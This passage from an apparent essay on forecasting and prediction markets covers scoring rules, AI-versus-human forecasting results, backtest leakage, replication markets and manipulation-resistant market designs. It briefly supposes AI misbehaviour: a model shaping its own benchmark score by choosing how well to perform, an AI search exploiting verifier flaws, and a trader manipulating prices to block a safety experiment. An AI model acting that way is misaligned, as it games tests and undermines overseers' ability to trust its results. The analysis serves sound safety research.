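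The main objection is that nobody can prove that a model of the physical world is accurate. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that we know neither the rules nor the current state of the real world in enough detail to get strong guarantees about it. For example, a proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change data in neighbouring rows. An attacker could use this to break a program even if its proof contains no errors.

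A capable AI system makes this problem worse. If it searches for plans that pass the verifier, it may find one that passes only because of an error in the world model, much as Kumar's disproof passed because of an error in the kernel.

Ammann, who helped write the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees were always relative to a world model. Engineers already use imperfect models to design bridges and aircraft. A model can also be deliberately conservative. If nobody knows exactly how long a valve takes to close, the proof can cover every closing time from one to five seconds. Operators can then compare the plant's behaviour with the model's predictions and shut the system down if they differ.

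The reply is convincing for a plant with well-understood physics and a few valves. Stating the assumptions also gives engineers something specific to test, which they rarely have with a language model. But monitoring helps only if the sensors measure the right thing and there is still time to stop. The reply is much less convincing for an AI system that gives advice, writes software or negotiates, because the harm can depend on how millions of people respond, and nobody has a model of those responses with a known margin of error.

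## Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

Nobody can prove how millions of people will respond to a new AI system, but a forecaster can put a probability on a particular outcome and wait. A single outcome shows little about the quality of the forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been a good one, because three in ten such events should fail to happen. One outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. People can check the forecaster's record over many questions, and their trust in the next forecast has to rest on that record.

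### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

This is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof. If an event has probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

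*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the squared term is smallest when *p* = *q*. For events that happen 60% of the time, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, and a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.28. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 60% would do best by saying 100%.

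The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, usually with the sign reversed so that lower is better. In the same example, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.67 on average and a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.78. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating forecasters of rare disasters. However, a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes a forecaster's average score infinite, however good their other forecasts were.

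### How long a record has to be

On a single question, the worse forecaster often wins. In the example, the one who says 0.8 beats the one who says 0.6 whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The overconfident forecaster's score is 0.12 better on those questions and 0.28 worse on the rest, so it is 0.04 worse on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.196. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.196/√*n*. The expected difference reaches two standard errors when

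*n* = (2 × 0.196 / 0.04)² ≈ 96.

Even with 96 questions, the measured difference would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 190 questions.

Smaller differences need much longer records. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster who beats the market price by 0.02 needs about 350 questions for an 80% chance of showing it, and one who beats it by 0.01 needs four times as many. (In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability.)

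The questions also have to be independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how a contestant could exploit a benchmark full of questions about American politics, most of which depend on who wins the next presidential election. If each side has an even chance, an honest forecaster stays near 50% on many of them. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain. A proper scoring rule gives the honest forecaster the better expected score, but the gambler's guess is right half the time, and the gambler then probably tops the leaderboard.

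### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Suppose half the events in a set happen. Someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another forecaster says 90% for half the events and 10% for the rest, and the events in each group happen at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09.

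A standard formula splits the Brier score into the uncertainty of the events, plus the calibration error, minus the resolution. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. For both forecasters, the uncertainty is 0.25 and the calibration error is zero, but the first has a resolution of zero and the second has a resolution of 0.16.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor resolution, because fixing it requires no new knowledge about the events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, found that language models tend to hedge towards 50%. In the system, ten AI agents research each question separately, and a supervisor agent looks for evidence to settle their disagreements. The system then corrects for hedging by multiplying the logarithm of the odds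 by √3, which turns 70% into 81% and leaves 50% unchanged. On one benchmark, a correction of this kind improved the score of the agents' average forecast from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It would make an already overconfident forecaster worse.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on tournament-style questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark that uses only questions about the future, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which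 often concern one-off events. The institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better, and projected parity for late 2026.

The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so they have not had a recent chance to compete. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions each side answered, but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

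Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots chosen by their results on other questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the people won. According to Metaculus, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The spring score covered 99 questions and had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

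*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a summer score of −0.26. The *p*-value of 0.935 implies a confidence interval of about six points either way, so a small gap is plausible but one like that of 2025 is very unlikely. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August AI agents held first place and five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents.

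Market prices are a harder standard, because they already combine what many traders know. The AIA Forecaster's Brier scores show how much the comparison matters:

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 498 from ForecastBench, already resolved | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 |
| 322 from active markets, each at five dates, already resolved | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 |
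| 64 from live markets, August 2025 | 0.1002 | Market price, 0.1111 |

The lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters is far too small to establish with 498 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it would take roughly 12,000. On the active markets, the system scored worse than the market price, but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106, slightly better than the price alone, so the system had some information that the traders lacked.

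Many ForecastBench entrants see a market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, Dominus (2026) finds that 442 did significantly worse than the market and that none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price they were shown, which is a little unfair because the scoring uses the price on the day forecasts were due, and the entrants saw one from ten days earlier. The earlier price was less accurate (0.0843 against 0.0767), so some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw.

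In a second, stronger comparison, ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without access to the market price. On an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 71. An AI system's record on questions with a market price is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a research question that has no market.

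### When the answer leaks into the test

Live tests take months, so developers usually test a system on questions that have already resolved, asking it to forecast as if from an earlier date. If any information from after that date reaches the system, its score means little.

Outcomes can leak into a forecast through the model's training data. A model trained on news from 2025 may already have learned who won an election that year. Telling it to ignore events after the forecast date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's performance on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, even after adjusting for difficulty, it is probably recalling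 answers.

Developers' stated cutoffs are only approximate, so a model's release date is a safer limit on what its training data could include. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They note that the date could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

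Search is the other main way answers leak to a forecaster. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used search engines' date filters to look for pages from before each of 393 resolved questions opened. For 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave away the answer. One page about missile tests was first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. A 2016 article leaked information only through its sidebar, which linked to news of a launch in December 2023.

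To measure the effect of the leaks, the team took 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned the answer. A model scored 0.242 when it read only clean pages, hardly better than saying 50% every time, and 0.108 when it read the pages with the strongest leaks. The gap overstates the effect on an ordinary test, where many questions have no such page. But a poor forecaster with leaked pages can get a score close to those of superforecasters.

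The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Paleka and colleagues use the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which someone could have asked in 2021. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions whose answer would be known by the test date whatever the outcome.

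Alur and colleagues estimated that leakage affected 1.65% of their search results. Removing every response that an AI judge flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a manual audit of 502 responses found that the judge had caught 16 leaks and missed 9. A small share of search results can also affect many questions. If a question draws on 50 results and each has an independent 1.65% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 56%. Outcomes could not leak in the test on 64 live markets, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that this test included no superforecasters.

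Builders of forecasting bots face the same choice between slow tests and doubtful ones. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prizewinners for *Programming Prescience*. These builders often tested their bots piecemeal and added complexity that did not help. Several used a shorter tournament that gives results every two weeks.

### Checks before the outcome arrives

While they wait for the outcome, researchers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. The simplest test is to ask about a claim and its negation, preferably in separate sessions so that an AI system can't copy its first answer. If it gives a 70% chance that a model will pass an exam and a 40% chance that it won't, the probabilities add up to 110% instead of 100%. A forecaster that paid 70 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the model passes, and 40 cents for one worth a dollar if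 it doesn't, would spend $1.10 and get back one dollar whatever happens.

Conditional probabilities allow less obvious tests. The chance that two things both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model this year, a 60% chance that the model will pass a safety evaluation if the company releases it, and a 20% chance of both. The last figure should be 30%. If the forecaster will buy or sell at its own probabilities, a trader can make a certain profit of 10 cents:

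| Trader's bet | Released, passes | Released, fails | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a dollar contract on "released and passes" for 20 cents | +80 | −20 | −20 |
| Sells a dollar contract on "passes" for 60 cents, with a refund if there is no release | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Sells a 60-cent contract on "released" for 30 cents | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| Total, in cents | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Researchers can use the size of the guaranteed loss to measure incoherence without knowing the outcome. A guaranteed loss also shows that the forecaster could have done better. In the exam example, changing 70% and 40% to 65% and 35% improves the average Brier score over the two questions by 0.0025 whether or not the model passes.

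That improvement is tiny compared with the penalty for being wrong. If the model fails, the repaired forecasts still score 0.4225. A forecaster could say 99% and 1%, pass the coherence test and be wrong about almost everything. Failing the test proves that at least one probability needs to change, but passing it is no evidence that any of them is close to the truth, because a system that derives all its answers from one mistaken assumption will also be very coherent.

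*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did much worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show whether the condition causes the outcome, which is what people care about. For example, companies may add extra monitoring where they expect trouble, so incidents could be more common at those companies even if monitoring doesn't cause them. The institute is studying the difference between correlation and causation in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

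If a question resolves in 2040, waiting for part of the period to pass is a weak test of a forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance over ten years and another gives it 5%, and both spread the risk evenly. The chance of two years passing without the event is 87% under the first forecast and 99% under the second. After those two years, someone who began with equal confidence in both should favour the second by only 53 to 47. Researchers can learn more by asking the same forecasters about nearer events on which they disagree sharply, but nobody can yet check whether an AI system that forecasts well over three months also does so over fifteen years.

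### Forecasts about AI safety

A question such as "Will the company's next model score above 90% on this honesty benchmark?" can resolve within months. To make it a fair test, someone has to specify in advance the benchmark version, the number of attempts, the deadline and who will run it. The forecaster should also have no influence over the result. An AI model that predicts its own score could make the prediction come true by choosing how well to perform.

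Scored forecasts of this kind could help automated alignment researchers choose experiments. If an agent has to state a probability of success before each run, its developers soon have hundreds of scored forecasts. They can then check how well its probabilities match the results before relying on its forecast for an experiment that is too expensive to run.

No such record can exist for "AI systems will permanently take control from people before 2040", because the event can happen only once, and if it does, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. If people compute scores only in worlds where the disaster did not happen, a forecast of 0% always scores best, whatever the forecaster believes. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy here would train them to be complacent.

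Forecasters with a good record on politics and economics may not do as well on AI. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem within the year. OpenAI's agents solved one in September. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence, though Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

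### Predicting the wet-laboratory trial

A trial of AI assistance in biology gave forecasters a safety question with a definite answer. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts:

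| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The superforecasters came closest, though they also expected the rate to double. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

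The trial was imprecise, since the actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group runs from about 2% to 13%, which easily excludes the virologists' forecast of 40% but only narrowly excludes the superforecasters' 16%. The differences between the groups of forecasters were also not statistically significant, and this was a single trial. The result is some evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology for such questions, but far from enough to rank the groups with confidence.

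Parry and colleagues also used the trial as a proxy for a more important question: the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results. When forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median rose to 0.7%. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, but this doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

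The trial tested the forecasters' predictions about novices in a laboratory, but not how they converted those predictions into a risk of an outbreak. If no outbreak occurred in 2028, that would do little to show whether the risk was 0.2% or 0.7%. The forecasters also predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7% of the AI group would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

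## Prediction markets on research claims

A forecast about an experiment is most useful before anyone runs the experiment, when nobody can score the forecast yet. If forecasters disagree at that point, someone has to decide how much weight to give each of them. In a prediction market, the forecasters' own bets determine those weights. Those with good evidence can bet heavily, and those who are often wrong lose money and influence.

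To open a market on a published finding, an organiser states what will count as a replication, such as a statistically significant effect in the same direction in a new sample of 500 people. Participants then trade contracts that pay a dollar if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to profit by buying below 70 cents. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so people usually read the closing price as the traders' combined estimate of the probability. This is only approximate, because cautious traders stop buying before the price reaches their estimate, and rich traders can move the price further than poor ones.

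### The price formula

A market on an obscure finding may attract only a few dozen traders, who are rarely online at the same time. An automated market maker solves this problem. It is a program that is always ready to buy or sell, at a price it calculates from the trades so far. A common formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, write it in terms of a cost function *C*. If traders have bought *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, then

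*C* = *b* ln(exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)),

"yes" price = exp(*y*/*b*) / (exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)).

A trade costs the amount by which it increases *C*. The organiser chooses *b*, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet. *C* is 100 ln 2, or 69.3, and the price is 0.50. A trader who buys 50 "yes" shares raises *C* to 97.4, so the shares cost 28.1, and the price moves to about 0.62. A second trader thinks this is too high and buys 90.5 "no" shares for 44.2, which brings the price down to 0.40.

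| | Price moves | Profit if the finding replicates | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 0.50 to 0.62 | +21.9 | −28.1 |
| Second trader | 0.62 to 0.40 | −44.2 | +46.3 |
| Organiser | | +22.3 | −18.2 |

Under this formula, traders earn money for improving the market's logarithmic score. If the finding fails to replicate, the second trader has raised the probability of the actual outcome from 0.38 to 0.60, and earns 100 ln(0.60/0.38), or about 46. A trader with enough money earns the most on average by moving the price to the probability they believe. The organiser pays for any overall improvement, but cannot lose more than 69.3 on this market, however many people trade.

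### What human traders know about replication

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) describe an early test in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*. They ran two-week markets on 44 psychology findings that other researchers were about to replicate. Each participant received $100 to trade with, and nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to carry out. Counting a closing price above 50 cents as a prediction that the finding would replicate, the markets were right on 29 of the 41 replications that were finished (71%). The average of the traders' estimates, collected before trading began, was right on 23 of 40 (58%).

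Only 16 of the 41 findings (39%) replicated, so predicting failure every time would have been right for 25 of them (61%), which makes the 71% less impressive. But the traders did not know the failure rate in advance, and their average price of 55 cents implied a replication rate well above 39%.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled this project with three others. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, which covers the same four projects, reports that the markets were right on 76 of 104 findings (73%) and the surveys on 68 of 103 (66%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered replications of classic experiments on social psychology and decision-making. The traders again expected too many successes, predicting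 that 70% of the replications would succeed when 57% did. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69.

The SCORE programme collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checks these forecasts against 37 replications. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and trading. Another, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. Replication Markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and repliCATS 68%. Both had an AUC of 0.76, which means that, given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the forecasts rank them correctly about 76% of the time. With only 37 replications, the 73% has a confidence interval from roughly 57% to 85%, so the study can't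 show that trading works better than discussion.

An error rate of 27% is far too high to accept claims based on the market alone. If a market had that error rate for both true and false claims, and one in ten new claims were true, it would accept 73 true claims and 243 false ones out of every 1,000. About 23% of the accepted claims would be true, compared with 10% of all the claims, so the market would still be a reasonable way to choose which claims to test next.

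A price estimates the chance that a replication will succeed, which is slightly different from the chance that the claim is true. Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of succeeding if the claim is true and a 2.5% chance if it is false. A price of 0.55 then implies a 60% chance that the claim is true. A successful replication would raise this to 98%, and a failed one would lower it to 13%. Dreber and colleagues made similar calculations for their 44 hypotheses. The median probability that a hypothesis was true was 9% before the original study and 56% after it. It then rose to 98% for the findings that replicated and fell to 6% for those that did not. One replication was much more informative than the market, as Chandrashekar and colleagues also concluded.

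### Machine forecasts of the same kind

SCORE also funded three automated systems, including a market where only bots traded. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spread of the systems' scores somewhat resembled the spread of human judgements, but the scores did not separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. The developers built the systems to predict human experts' judgements, and a system can match the overall pattern of those judgements without identifying which claims are weak.

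Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe how such a bot market works and what can go wrong. A program summarises each paper in 41 numbers, such as its statistical results and facts about its authors. Each bot represents one of 402 earlier replications and bets on new papers with similar numbers. It buys "yes" if its own study replicated and "no" if it didn't.

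In April 2023, the team tried the bots on 30 findings. Every closing price was between 0.61 and 0.76, so the bot market predicted that all 30 would replicate, but only 17 did. Its prices were close to the general success rate and carried little information about individual papers.

Adding human traders helped only slightly. Chakravorti and colleagues report that mixed markets usually matched or beat the bots on the average distance between price and outcome, which across the six fields was 0.45 for the mixed markets and 0.47 for the bots. But someone who gave every finding a 100% chance would have scored better, at 0.43, because absolute distance rewards overconfidence. The mixed markets' closing prices predicted 16 of the 30 findings correctly, one fewer than the bots' prices did.

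Newer systems have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a public competition to predict replication outcomes. It judged entries by Brier score against a baseline of 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated among the top-rated fifth | Replicated among the bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132, social and behavioural science | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | |
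| 2 | 130, social and behavioural science | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41, health behaviour | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives a median AUC of 0.66 for the second round, up from 0.53 in the first. The teams received the first round's outcomes to train on before the second, which probably explains part of the jump. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the Center for Open Science suggests that the third round went worse partly because the teams had become used to a replication rate above 50%, whereas only 46% of the health claims replicated. The figures count only each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they are somewhat too favourable. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the organisers want scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such systems.

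### Predicting experiments before anyone runs them

A published paper's sample size and *p*-value offer clues about whether its result will replicate, but a new idea has no such data. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can judge ideas for AI research from their descriptions alone. Given two methods and a set of benchmarks, the model predicts which method will score higher.

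The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The model chose the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, all published after its training cutoff. On pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while 25 human experts scored 48.9%, about the level of chance. Models without this training, such as o3, also performed at chance.

Accuracy was 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some of which an AI system had generated. This figure matters most for novel claims, and it is much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Published pairs may be easier because authors tend to describe the method they favour in more convincing detail, although the researchers ran many tests for superficial clues and found no sign that the system relied on them.

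Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached 77.1% with a much smaller model, against 61.1% for GPT-5. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. In their main test, the new ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training data, so the model could learn which kinds of method were winning at the time, an advantage it wouldn't have when predicting whether next year's ideas will work.

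The latest models can also estimate how much an idea will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks. One change added a second predictor and averaged its answers with those of the first, which cut the error measure from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models then predicted the new score for each of 269 changes from the idea, the code and the old score.

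Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, meaning the actual results accounted for about half of the variation in them. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea it ranked highest would capture about 70% (the square root of 0.49) of the gain from the best available idea. *R*² varied by task, from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

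The 82% may be too high for ordinary research, where researchers normally choose between ideas that are all meant to help. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the ideas to be meant to make the score worse, so that the outcomes would be balanced. A model that recognised an idea's purpose would therefore often get the direction right.

Natural science looks harder to predict. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues gave models 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts were about 80% accurate on results they considered predictable without running the experiment, and about 5% accurate on those they considered unpredictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. In a market, the experts could bet mainly on the results they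 considered predictable, whereas the models would bet as heavily on their bad predictions as on their good ones.

### Paying out on a random sample

A market needs an outcome to pay out on, and replicating every claim would use up the money that the market was supposed to save. Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on many claims and replicating only a random few. With 100 claims and enough money for ten replications, this could work as follows:

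1. The organiser opens 100 markets and announces the rules.
2. People trade, and all the markets close.
3. A public lottery picks ten of the claims.
4. Independent teams replicate those ten, and the organiser settles the bets on them at ten times the normal rate.
5. The organiser refunds every bet on the other 90.

All 100 claims end up with a price. In an ordinary market, a trader who buys a share for 50 cents and puts the chance of replication at 70% expects to make 20 cents. Here, the same trader has a one-in-ten chance of a bet with an expected profit of $2, which also averages 20 cents. Without the higher rate, the expected profit would be only 2 cents, hardly enough to make reading the paper worthwhile. But a 50-cent share can now lose the trader $5, so the organiser has to ask for larger deposits.

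The lottery has to come after trading closes, or traders will study only the ten chosen claims. The method also works only for claims that somebody could test at an acceptable cost. If no experiment could settle any of the 100 claims, the market would have no results to base payouts on.

### When prices decide what to test

An organiser may prefer to use market prices to decide which claims to spend money testing. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried this with 41 published experiments and 162 traders. They promised to replicate the 12 findings with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the remaining 17 at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%). So the prices were informative, but an organiser who had rejected the bottom 12 without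 testing them would have rejected four findings that replicated.

The two random choices were meant to protect the incentives. To see why, suppose a company can test only one of two methods automated alignment researchers (AARs) developed for making a model more honest. It opens a market on whether each method will pass a fresh test, promises to test whichever has the higher price, and refunds all bets on the other. Method A trades at 0.60, which is about right. Method B trades at 0.55, but one trader knows that its real chance of passing is 0.10.

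If this trader honestly pushes B down to 0.10, the company tests A, refunds the bets on B, and the trader earns nothing. The trader does better by pushing A down to 0.50 and B only to 0.51. The company then tests B, the trader gets a refund on A, and with *b* = 100 the bet against B has an expected profit of about 7. Both prices end up wrong, and the company has tested the worse method.

The company can remove the temptation to manipulate prices by choosing partly at random which method to test. Suppose it tests the higher-priced method with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%, and divides each payout by the probability of the test it depends on. A trader who honestly pushes B down to 0.10 now expects a profit of about 45, whichever method is more likely to be tested. The manipulation would bring in only about 5, because the false bet against A now loses money on average. Holzmeister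 and colleagues scaled their traders' payoffs in the same way.

For safety research, the refund rule has a more serious weakness. A trader that wants to stop an experiment can bet against it until its price is too low for the company to run it, and then get all its money back. If A's real chance is 0.60, pushing its price down to 0.10 is free under the refund rule, but loses the trader about 75 on average under the random rule. Other traders can also push the price back up if they notice and have enough money.

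Even with a random rule, the company gets few results for low-priced methods. If it tests only one in ten of them, it will take a long time to discover that the market consistently undervalues a certain kind of idea.

### Markets that settle themselves

Some claims are beyond the reach of any affordable test, such as whether a training method would keep a model honest through ten years of unsupervised work. Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that pays traders according to a later trader's forecast instead of the outcome. It works in five steps:

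1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each one sees all the earlier forecasts, adds their own private evidence and reports a probability.
2. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. When it closes, the last report becomes the reference forecast, *r*.
4. The last *k* traders, including the one who set *r*, receive a flat fee.
5. A trader before them who changed the forecast from *p* to *q* receives *r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), multiplied by whatever sum the organiser chooses.

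The logarithmic market scoring rule determines each trader's payment, with the final report, *r*, in place of the real outcome. A trader who raises the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70 earns 0.167 if the final report is 0.80 and loses 0.172 if it is 0.40.

A trader's expected payment is highest when *q* equals the final report they expect. For an honest trader, this is their own current belief, because if they expected well-informed successors to end up higher on average, they should already have raised their own estimate.

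The market is vulnerable because the last trader has read the earlier reports, so a false report could pull the final forecast towards itself. The last trader, who serves as the reference, therefore has to know substantially more than the trader whose payment depends on that forecast. The reference trader has access to everything in the earlier reports, and the gap of *k* traders between the two adds at least *k* further pieces of evidence. Any single false report matters less as this evidence accumulates.

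Srinivasan and colleagues derive an upper limit on this influence, which can be used to calculate how large *k* has to be. Suppose each trader has a private clue that points to the right answer with a known probability, and the organiser wants to ensure that no trader can expect their own false report to shift the final forecast by more than one percentage point.

| How often each clue is right | Later traders that are enough |
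|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |

Fewer may be enough, since these numbers come from an upper limit. But the proof also assumes that traders start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly, and have clues whose errors are independent. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, which means nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria. In one, everyone repeats the starting forecast, so nobody improves on it and the scoring formula pays nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested the mechanism on real traders, and say such tests are the most important next step.

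### Can a few traders fix the result?

An obvious objection to any market without a real outcome is that traders could manipulate it. In the simplest version, the market pays out according to its own closing price, so a rich trader can buy until the price reaches the level they want. Other traders have no reason to resist, because no outcome will prove the manipulator wrong. Closing the market at a random point makes this harder. If 20 of 100 traders are manipulators and each of the 100 is equally likely to be last, the manipulators have only a 20% chance of setting the reference forecast.

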